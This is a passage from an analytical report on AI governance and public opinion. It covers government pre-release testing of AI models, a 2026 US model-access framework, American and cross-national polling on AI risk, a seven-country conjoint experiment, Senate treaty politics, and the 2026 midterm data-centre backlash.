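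Companies were slower to let governments test their models. Several had agreed at the Bletchley summit to allow testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute that access. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its American counterpart. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies a point for sharing information with the government.

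Under the agreements, the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before the end of 2024. In 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. Few voters had heard of the institutes, so public pressure on this issue cannot have been strong.

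### The American access framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed officials. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's next steps to that announcement. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), President Trump postponed signing an order on AI security, planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. A draft had asked companies to submit their models up to 90 days before release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives objected that this would slow them down, and that the final version cut the period to 30 days.

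Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

1. Officials test how good AI models are at hacking, using a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which are capable enough for the framework to cover.
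2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because companies had seen what could happen if they resisted. A White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

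Officials finished the AI review framework around the start of August but did not publish it. By September, large companies had read it but most developers of open models had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Groups on the left and the right wanted it released. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September. Allen (2026) complained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that even the framework's legal basis was unknown.

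On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. One is the seven-page framework itself, and most of the others are emails telling AI companies which partners could have early access. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the government's reasons, which include national security and commercial confidentiality. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of models and their hacking abilities would interest criminals. The case for withholding what companies had agreed to do seems weaker.

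The framework is strong evidence that AI companies will accept new oversight without a public campaign for it. In this case, officials feared a specific capability and had the power to block a release. The framework is also evidence of the drawbacks of giving the public little say. The companies helped shorten the review, and voters can't object to the terms because they aren't allowed to read them.

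The administration later made a separate, non-binding accord with the leading companies. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines came three months after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for outside evaluators, so public alarm may have had more influence here than in June.

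### A substitute for law?

Critics worry that partnerships weaken public pressure for regulation. A government can point to companies' promises to show anxious voters that it has acted, while the companies avoid legally enforceable rules. Experiments reported by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz in 2019 support this concern. American voters, environmental activists and government officials all became less supportive of strict regulation when they learned that companies had adopted modest voluntary measures. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, and governments usually try to secure that level of participation.

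AI companies may not keep their voluntary safety commitments. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry set up a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that companies in the programme improved their environmental record more slowly in the 1990s than companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members who ignored its rules, and the White House and Seoul commitments have none either.

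Defenders reply that partnerships build skills and contacts that a later agreement will need. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes people who thought the commitments were a good first step because they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, similarly thinks the June order set up the basic structure of a workable system but should have made it compulsory.

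Voluntary commitments sometimes become rules. In October 2023, three months after companies made the first White House commitments, President Joe Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with a binding law, calls for safety frameworks much like those promised in Seoul. Chemical companies also came to support the treaty that protects the ozone layer, so working with an industry does not rule out strong limits on it.

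But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, and by December 2026 Congress had still not turned them into law, though it might not have passed such a law without them either. The experiments suggest that the commitments made a law somewhat less likely by reassuring people. The testing agreements probably made a good law easier to write, because officials now know much more about what to test. A campaigner could therefore welcome the testing and still tell voters that the commitments are not enough.

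Skills and contacts help an international agreement only if they extend across borders. Those from the joint British and American tests did, but those from the 2026 framework might not. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, American officials will learn a lot about the most dangerous models while their allies learn less than they did in 2024.

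## What people in different countries know, fear and want

American voters can't read the framework that governs the release of the most powerful AI models, but pollsters have often asked them what the government should do about AI. In the autumn of 2026, most wanted AI to develop more slowly and stay under human control. It is much less clear whether they wanted an agreement with other countries. The best cross-national experiment suggests that people in the United States and China, the two countries an agreement would need most, are the least interested in international rules.

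### American opinion in autumn 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so the poll is a better guide to national opinion than online surveys of volunteers.

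The pollsters also asked how important various goals should be to the government. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But people could call every goal very important, so their answers don't show which goals they would give up for others.

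Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control, but 76% of Democrats said that AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to call the risks of AI very serious, by 53% to 29%, in a poll that YouGov ran for The Economist on 18–21 September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people who want AI to slow down don't want it to stop. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four options for what American AI companies should do. It found that 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

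All of these polls came after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, but it is hard to tell how much either event changed opinion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. YouGov, however, described concerns as rising quickly. Perhaps the events made people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing what they expected from AI in their daily lives. Fear of a catastrophe was common by then. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

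### Jobs, schools, misuse and loss of control

People who say they are worried about AI may have different harms in mind, and job loss is among the most common. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Far fewer, 30%, feared that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a broader question in 2026 and found that 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours.

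The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in education also rose, from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

More people worry about deliberate misuse of AI than about loss of control, the danger that campaigners for a ban on superintelligence stress most. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. The two fears call for different international agreements. A ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent AI that nobody can control. Someone who mainly fears criminals or terrorists might prefer an agreement to keep dangerous models out of their hands, and might be happy for the government to build more powerful ones.

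One person can hold several of these fears at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A pollster would count Theusch as concerned, but he doesn't sound likely to pressure anyone.

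Distrust may add to this sense of helplessness. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

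### How wording changes the totals

The share of people who say they are concerned about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll said they were very or somewhat concerned. Within days of that poll, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious". Someone who is mildly uneasy will say "somewhat concerned" when asked directly, but may pick a gentler word from a list.

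A neutral option has a similar effect. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. In the Annenberg poll, which offered a neutral option, 30% chose it and only 49% were opposed.

Support for stopping AI is even more sensitive to wording. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that more than two-thirds of about 1,300 likely voters supported Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's poll described earlier, 64% wanted an immediate pause. But when Quinnipiac's poll also offered a slowdown as an option, only 30% wanted to stop. Many people therefore seem to support a pause only because the poll doesn't offer a milder option.

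Organisations with a stake in the answer also commission many of the polls. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, conducted the poll on Sanders's proposal, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. Sponsors can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish, though their polls aren't necessarily wrong.

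Safety standards are popular in polls whether or not the pollster favours regulation. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that does, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and compared mandatory standards with a series of alternatives. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the standards won every time and that having no regulation always lost. Quinnipiac, which has no such stake in the result, found that 86% of its respondents said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down.

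Most Americans do not reject AI altogether. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) asked whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. Almost two-thirds thought AI would let humanity push beyond its current limits.

### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 34% in the typical country and 16% in South Korea. Only 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 89% of Indians.

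Pew's survey did not include China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese figure probably overstates national enthusiasm, because Ipsos's online sample there is more urban and better educated than the general population.

In a European Union survey published in 2025, more than 60% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84% thought AI needed careful management. In a January 2025 YouGov poll in Britain, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw AI that is smarter than humans. This is one of the few polls on something close to ControlAI's ban, though it concerned a national law and ControlAI paid for it.

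People can tell a pollster that AI should be safe, innovative and governed by international law without giving up any of the three. Researchers have to make them choose between these goals to find out which they would put first.

### A choice between rules in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. One pair looked like this:

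| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| The rules would come from | government authorities | technology firms |
| The rules would apply at the | national level | international level |

In this pair, someone who wants both safety and international rules has to decide which matters more. We learn little from a single answer, because a person might pick Proposal 1 for its safety, its government authorities or its national level. But a computer mixed the features at random across more than 128,000 pairs, so the safety and innovation proposals were otherwise the same on average. If people chose the safety proposals more often, safety must have been the reason.

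People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large.

Countries differ widely around these averages. The table gives each gap in percentage points, and a minus sign means that people preferred the opposite. "Unclear" marks gaps so small that they could be due to chance.

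| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national | Government over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Germany | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| United States | 17 | 0 (unclear) | 3 |
| South Africa | 14 | 7 | −3 (unclear) |
| Brazil | 9 | 5 | −3 |
| India | 3 (unclear) | 5 | 2 (unclear) |
| China | 1 (unclear) | −4 | 10 |

People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. These two countries have the most powerful AI industries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where public opinion also reflects a country's competitive position.

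At least in December 2025, neither the American nor the Chinese public was asking for international rules. This is a problem for the claim that public pressure will bring about an agreement, because an agreement that restricts AI needs both countries. British and German voters could press their governments to support one, but those governments can't slow American or Chinese companies by themselves.

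Having no preference for international rules is different from opposing them, so the result need not discourage campaigners much. Adding up Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates suggests that Americans would choose a safety-first proposal from governments over an average alternative about 60% of the time, whether the proposal was national or international. An American politician would therefore probably neither lose nor gain support by making a safety agreement international. Chinese respondents would choose the international version about 54% of the time and the national one about 58%, mainly because they like government rules.

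People across the seven countries wanted international rules most for military AI, with a gap of 5 points, compared with about 2 for the workplace and policing. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare, and Americans again had no clear preference. Eleven months later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should be involved in starting major military operations. If so, they agreed on a subject where neither public had shown a preference for international rules. This fits the view that leaders can reach modest agreements without public pressure.

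The Chinese results need particular caution because people who live under an authoritarian government may hesitate to tell a researcher that companies or foreigners, rather than the government, should write the rules. Chinese respondents were among the most optimistic about AI, but they also expressed the strongest support of any country for regulating it, at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Many people seem to have answered without thinking hard. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so appearing first helped a proposal almost as much as prioritizing safety did. This doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions. Those who passed had similar or slightly stronger preferences.

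The experiment also did not test support for a specific treaty. "International level" could mean anything from shared technical standards to a ban with inspectors, and none of the proposals mentioned what a country would have to give up. Lundgren and Tallberg ran the experiment before the accidents of summer 2026. They found that people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, so the preference for safety might be even stronger now. Greater fear might not increase support for international rules, however, since seeing AI as riskier had less effect on that support.

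People with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety, but by about 8 points less than people with none of these advantages. Most senior officials belong to the first group. If they share its views, a government whose experts and officials start cooperation without public pressure may give safety less weight than its voters would.

### Slowing down and falling behind China

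The experiment's questions for Americans did not cover China, but other polls have. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This result is less decisive than it looks because the careful option did not mention that China might get ahead.

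Support falls when pollsters mention the risk of falling behind. In Politico's poll of September 2026, Americans split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found somewhat more support. In its April 2026 survey, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Around half of Americans therefore seem willing to accept some risk of falling behind.

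Reminders about China can also change people's minds. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, which the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich set up, asked people whether they wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% said yes, 14 points more than before. Politicians who oppose a slowdown therefore have an incentive to keep mentioning China.

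But these questions are about the United States slowing down without any promise from China, while an international agreement is meant to slow China down too. A voter who doesn't want the United States to fall behind could therefore support a treaty that slowed both countries, so polls about losing the lead probably understate support for such a treaty.

That voter would still have to believe that China would keep its side of the bargain. In the New Majority poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI, including 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans. This distrust is a serious obstacle to an agreement based on promises, but inspections exist because governments don't trust each other. The poll doesn't show whether Americans would trust inspectors.

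Other polls cover international bodies or China, but not an AI treaty. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should decide how the most advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations were among the top choices, ahead of AI companies. Kafura's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026), for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, favour cooperation and engagement with China in general. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), a Brookings Institution survey in December found that Democrats favoured cooperation, while Republicans wanted the United States to keep its advantage. Americans are therefore not hostile to working with China, but it is unclear how many would support doing so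 on AI, the technology in which the two countries compete hardest.

### Does concern rest on understanding?

Many people who want AI kept under control know little about it. Lundgren and Tallberg gave their respondents a quiz with three multiple-choice questions.

1. Which of these is an AI application? The answer was face recognition, and the alternatives included an electric pencil sharpener.
2. Which of these companies is known for developing AI? The answer was Anthropic, and the alternatives included the shipping company Maersk.
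3. Which of these is a feared consequence of AI? The answer was convincing fake videos, and the alternatives included a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles.

Only about 23% answered all three questions correctly. The wrong answers were so implausible that this suggests a low level of knowledge, even though some of those who made mistakes were probably not paying attention, and a person can understand AI's dangers without having heard of Anthropic.

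Many Americans also misunderstand how AI works. In an August 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, 45% said ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and 21% said it follows a script. Only 28% knew that it predicts which words come next. These misconceptions make the first step of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hard to accept, because someone who thinks ChatGPT follows a script may suppose that engineers could fix a dangerous AI system by rewriting the script.

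The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans on 22–28 June 2026 and found that they were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in developing AI as to say that the United States was, though many were unsure. American companies had the strongest models at the time, but people may have been thinking of robots or factories, where China is strong. Voters who believe their country is behind may see a slowdown as giving up, even though an agreement made at the time of the survey would have held back a Chinese competitor that was still catching up.

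Yet people don't seem to need much knowledge to want safety. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, those who answered every quiz question correctly preferred safety to innovation about as strongly as everyone else. They were somewhat more in favour of regulation and more strongly preferred government rules. Differences by age are also mixed. Younger Americans are more likely to say they understand AI well, according to CBS News (2026), and in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. But young people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

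Familiarity with AI may make Americans less inclined to slow down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT considered US leadership more important, even after RAND's researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. This is a correlation, and someone can use ChatGPT every day without having thought about superintelligence. Still, it counts against the assumption that people who learn more about AI will want their government to cooperate with rivals. Some may conclude that their own country must control such a powerful technology.

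## How public opinion reaches a government's foreign policy

Suppose most voters wanted an AI treaty. They could elect candidates who promised one, join a campaign that lobbied legislators, or send comments when a ministry asked for the public's views. Even if they did none of these, the government might act because of how it expected them to vote in the next election. Political scientists distinguish selection, in which voters replace their leaders with people who share their views, from responsiveness, in which leaders already in office change course to keep voters' support. Responsiveness can be much faster, because selection has to wait for elections and American senators, for example, serve six-year terms. But it requires politicians to care what the public thinks about foreign affairs.

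### Telling politicians what the public thinks

Governments usually have several reasons for a decision, so past decisions rarely show whether public opinion made a difference. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, ran an experiment on politicians instead. In 2015 they invited 288 current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, to take a survey, and 87 did. They read about an imaginary raid by terrorists from Lebanon, after which the Israeli government considered attacking the terrorists' bases. Each politician was randomly assigned to read either that more than 75% of voters wanted the attack and citizens were demonstrating for it, or that more than 75% opposed it and citizens were demonstrating against it.

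The politicians were more willing to attack when the public was in favour, and they expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage. But with only 87 people split into two groups, a gap of up to about 20 percentage points could arise by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that politicians respond to the public than of how strongly they respond.

Besides an opinion poll, the scenario also described extensive media coverage and letters to representatives (the full wording is in *Supplementary Information For “Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies”*), so the experiment tested the effect of public pressure rather than of opinion alone. Only 24% of respondents were still in parliament. The rest had no seat to lose, so sitting members might have responded more strongly.

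In a 2022 study, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia showed a randomly chosen group of British MPs real poll results on a British military presence in the South China Sea, and those MPs' own views moved towards the public's. Few British voters were probably thinking much about the South China Sea, so public opinion seems able to influence politicians even on issues that voters pay little attention to.

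Both studies recorded what politicians said in a survey, which did not commit them to anything. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson studied actual votes. In 2008 they polled New Mexico voters about a state spending plan and gave the local results to a random half of the state's representatives, who then voted much more in line with their districts than the other half did. But the spending plan was a domestic issue, and none of the three experiments involved a treaty or an industry lobbying hard against the public's view.

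Tomz and colleagues also tested selection by asking citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between imaginary parties or candidates. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's sex, race or experience. The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of security policy in real elections, because everyone in it saw a table setting out each side's security policy, and few voters study one before they vote.

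### Guessing what voters want

Politicians can respond to voters only if they know what voters want, and they often misjudge this. Between 2004 and 2024, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs repeatedly surveyed the American public alongside foreign-policy leaders from government, Congress, universities and the media. When it asked the leaders to estimate how many Americans held various views, they consistently underestimated public support for international engagement. A senator who made the same mistake about AI might oppose a treaty that voters at home would accept.

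Heaton describes research at the University of East Anglia which found that British politicians' assumptions about the media's influence seemed to shape foreign policy more than media coverage itself did. Some MPs apply a "Daily Mail test", imagining how a tabloid would present a policy before they decide on it.

If officials act on the reactions they expect from voters, campaigners may change policy by sending a thousand letters that make voters seem more concerned than they are.

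### Voters who follow their leaders

Politicians also influence voters' opinions. EGAP's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S* describes experiments with state legislators in the Midwest who held contentious positions on subjects such as taxes. The legislators sent letters to their constituents, and researchers randomly varied whether a letter stated the legislator's position and how fully it argued for it. In a separate survey, voters often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter offered little justification.

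Voters know less about treaties than about taxes, so they might rely on leaders even more. But Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* that the effect of leaders' messages varies by international issue, and that experiments on a single issue hide this. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* reports five experiments in which messages from leaders had inconsistent effects on Americans' views of foreign policy, while learning what other Americans thought had a consistent effect. The latter finding supports Tristan Harris's hope that people will act once they know others share their worries.

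Polls taken around the time of a treaty can mislead. If a president announced an AI agreement and support for it then rose to 70%, the agreement would look like a response to public demand even though the president had created that demand. Republican voters might be especially likely to follow the president's lead, since President Trump's statements about AI risk changed several times in autumn 2026.

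### Two-level games and the 67 votes

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other abroad, and each also needs approval at home. A country's win-set is the set of deals that would get that approval. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. Suppose the United States and China have agreed on everything in an AI treaty except how many inspections each country must allow per year. Many senators distrust China and want a lot of inspections.

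| Number of senators | Fewest inspections a year they would accept |
|---|---|
| 40 | 10 |
| 15 | 20 |
| 15 | 30 |
| 30 | None (they would reject any treaty) |

A treaty with 20 inspections would get 55 Senate votes and fail, while one with 30 would get 70 and pass. The American win-set therefore contains only treaties with at least 30 inspections. If China's leaders would accept no more than 25, the two countries cannot agree, even though most senators would vote for a treaty that China would sign.

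Public pressure could widen the American win-set. If worried voters persuaded 12 of the senators who had wanted 30 inspections to settle for 20, a treaty with 20 would get exactly 67 votes, and both countries could accept any number from 20 to 25.

Public pressure could also narrow the range of treaties the Senate would ratify. Suppose a treaty has the support of 67 senators, just enough to ratify it, but campaigners tell their supporters that only a permanent ban on superintelligence is good enough. If one of those senators votes no to please them, the treaty fails. ControlAI has reason to worry about half-measures, but refusing them can leave a country with no treaty. Voters who fear that China will cheat could have the same effect by making senators demand 50 inspections.

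Putnam saw that a small win-set can help a negotiator. If Chinese leaders believed the Senate would never accept fewer than 30 inspections, they might raise their own limit rather than lose the treaty. The tactic is risky because China's leaders can also say they are unable to compromise, and then neither side does.

The two-thirds rule also weakens the link between national opinion and whether the Senate approves a treaty. The 17 least populous states have about 7% of the American population but elect 34 senators, enough to block any treaty. Those senators would rarely all vote together, but a campaign that wins over California and New York gains only four votes.

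A US president can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement, and most US international agreements are made this way. They are easier to reach than treaties and easier to abandon. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. President Trump withdrew the United States, President Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

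The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the best test so far of whether worry about AI changes how Americans vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, as Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved 27 measures to limit data centres, including five complete bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that favoured them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments.

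Such a lopsided result would be hard to explain if people did not care. But measures usually reach the ballot where residents are already fighting over a project, so the 41 contests are not a fair sample of the country. Nine were also non-binding.

National polls seem to contradict each other about how much AI mattered. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, cites exit polls in which 56% of voters called data centres a major factor.

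Both figures can be right. Cygnal's seems to count each voter's main reason for their vote, while voters in the exit polls could call several things major factors. Someone who disliked data centres but cared most about the price of groceries would be among the 56% but not the 1%. Data centres were apparently a common secondary reason for a vote but very rarely the main one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

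Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that members of Congress with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published, 13 had such records. This is weak evidence without the same figure for Republicans who won. Newton's *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026) says voters also had other reasons to punish the party, including high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption.

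Few people voted mainly on AI, but politicians still responded to public opinion as if they could lose their jobs over it. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Shapiro won, and Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia had also taken a hard line. Eight days after the vote, the Republican senator Josh Hawley backed a nationwide moratorium.

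But opposing a local data centre is different from demanding an international treaty. Voters complained about electricity bills and water, and people in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". A voter who opposed a local data centre might be happy for it to be built in Canada. A company that loses one site can build elsewhere, as Meta could after Zeewolde, and Newton expects AI companies to do so.

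The bills before Congress after the election were domestic too. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes one that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and another that would set standards for tracking AI agents. Both had sponsors from each party. But in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Senate had blocked a Republican's bill requiring an emergency shutdown button.

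Newton fears a repeat of what happened with social media. From 2018, Congress spent about four years questioning executives and publishing reports, but produced almost no regulation. He blames this partly on members never agreeing on what "safe" social media would be. Anger about AI is similarly divided among concerns about jobs, children, electricity and extinction, and an international agreement would need many of the people who are angry to make the same demand.

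### Industry money and campaign groups

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the elections. Much of their money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced funding. It supported candidates from both parties.

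*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. According to Newton, Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars, not all of it on AI, and got almost nothing in return. Darlene Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, received $4.5 million from pro-AI donors but lost to Annie Andrews, who ran advertisements attacking Graham over data centres. The donations may even have helped Andrews make her case.

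Super PAC spending may influence policy even when the candidates it supports lose. A legislator who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertisements may quietly drop a bill, and election results won't show that. The industry can also lobby whoever wins.

Groups that want an international agreement focus on persuading legislators and holding protests. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. It organised a small protest outside Google DeepMind's London office and followed it within about two months with a letter in which 60 British lawmakers criticised Google.

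ControlAI relies on briefings and on messages from constituents. The roughly 110 UK lawmakers it had won over by March 2026 are less than a tenth of the members of the two Houses of Parliament. They also have less power over treaties than American senators do. British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties. The House of Commons can delay ratification, but a treaty does not need its approval. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament can therefore help mainly by persuading ministers.

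Counts of briefings and signatures do not show whether a group changed anyone's mind, since sympathetic legislators are the most likely to accept a meeting. ControlAI could find out by copying Butler and Nickerson's experiment: briefing a random half of 200 legislators, then comparing what the two halves said and how they voted over the next year.

### Asking the public for comments

Governments sometimes ask people directly what they think about AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three public consultations, held by Australia in 2023 and by Colombia and the United States in 2024. Few people took part in any of them.

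| Country | Time to respond | Responses | Roughly one for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9 weeks | 510 | 50,000 people |
| Colombia | 9 days | 73 | 700,000 people |
| United States | 5 weeks | 326 | 1 million people |

The governments did little to attract more comments. The American consultation, on AI models whose weights anyone can download, had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry asked for comments on its draft plan in an announcement that didn't include the plan, and at least one person had trouble finding it. More than half of the Colombian responses came from academics.

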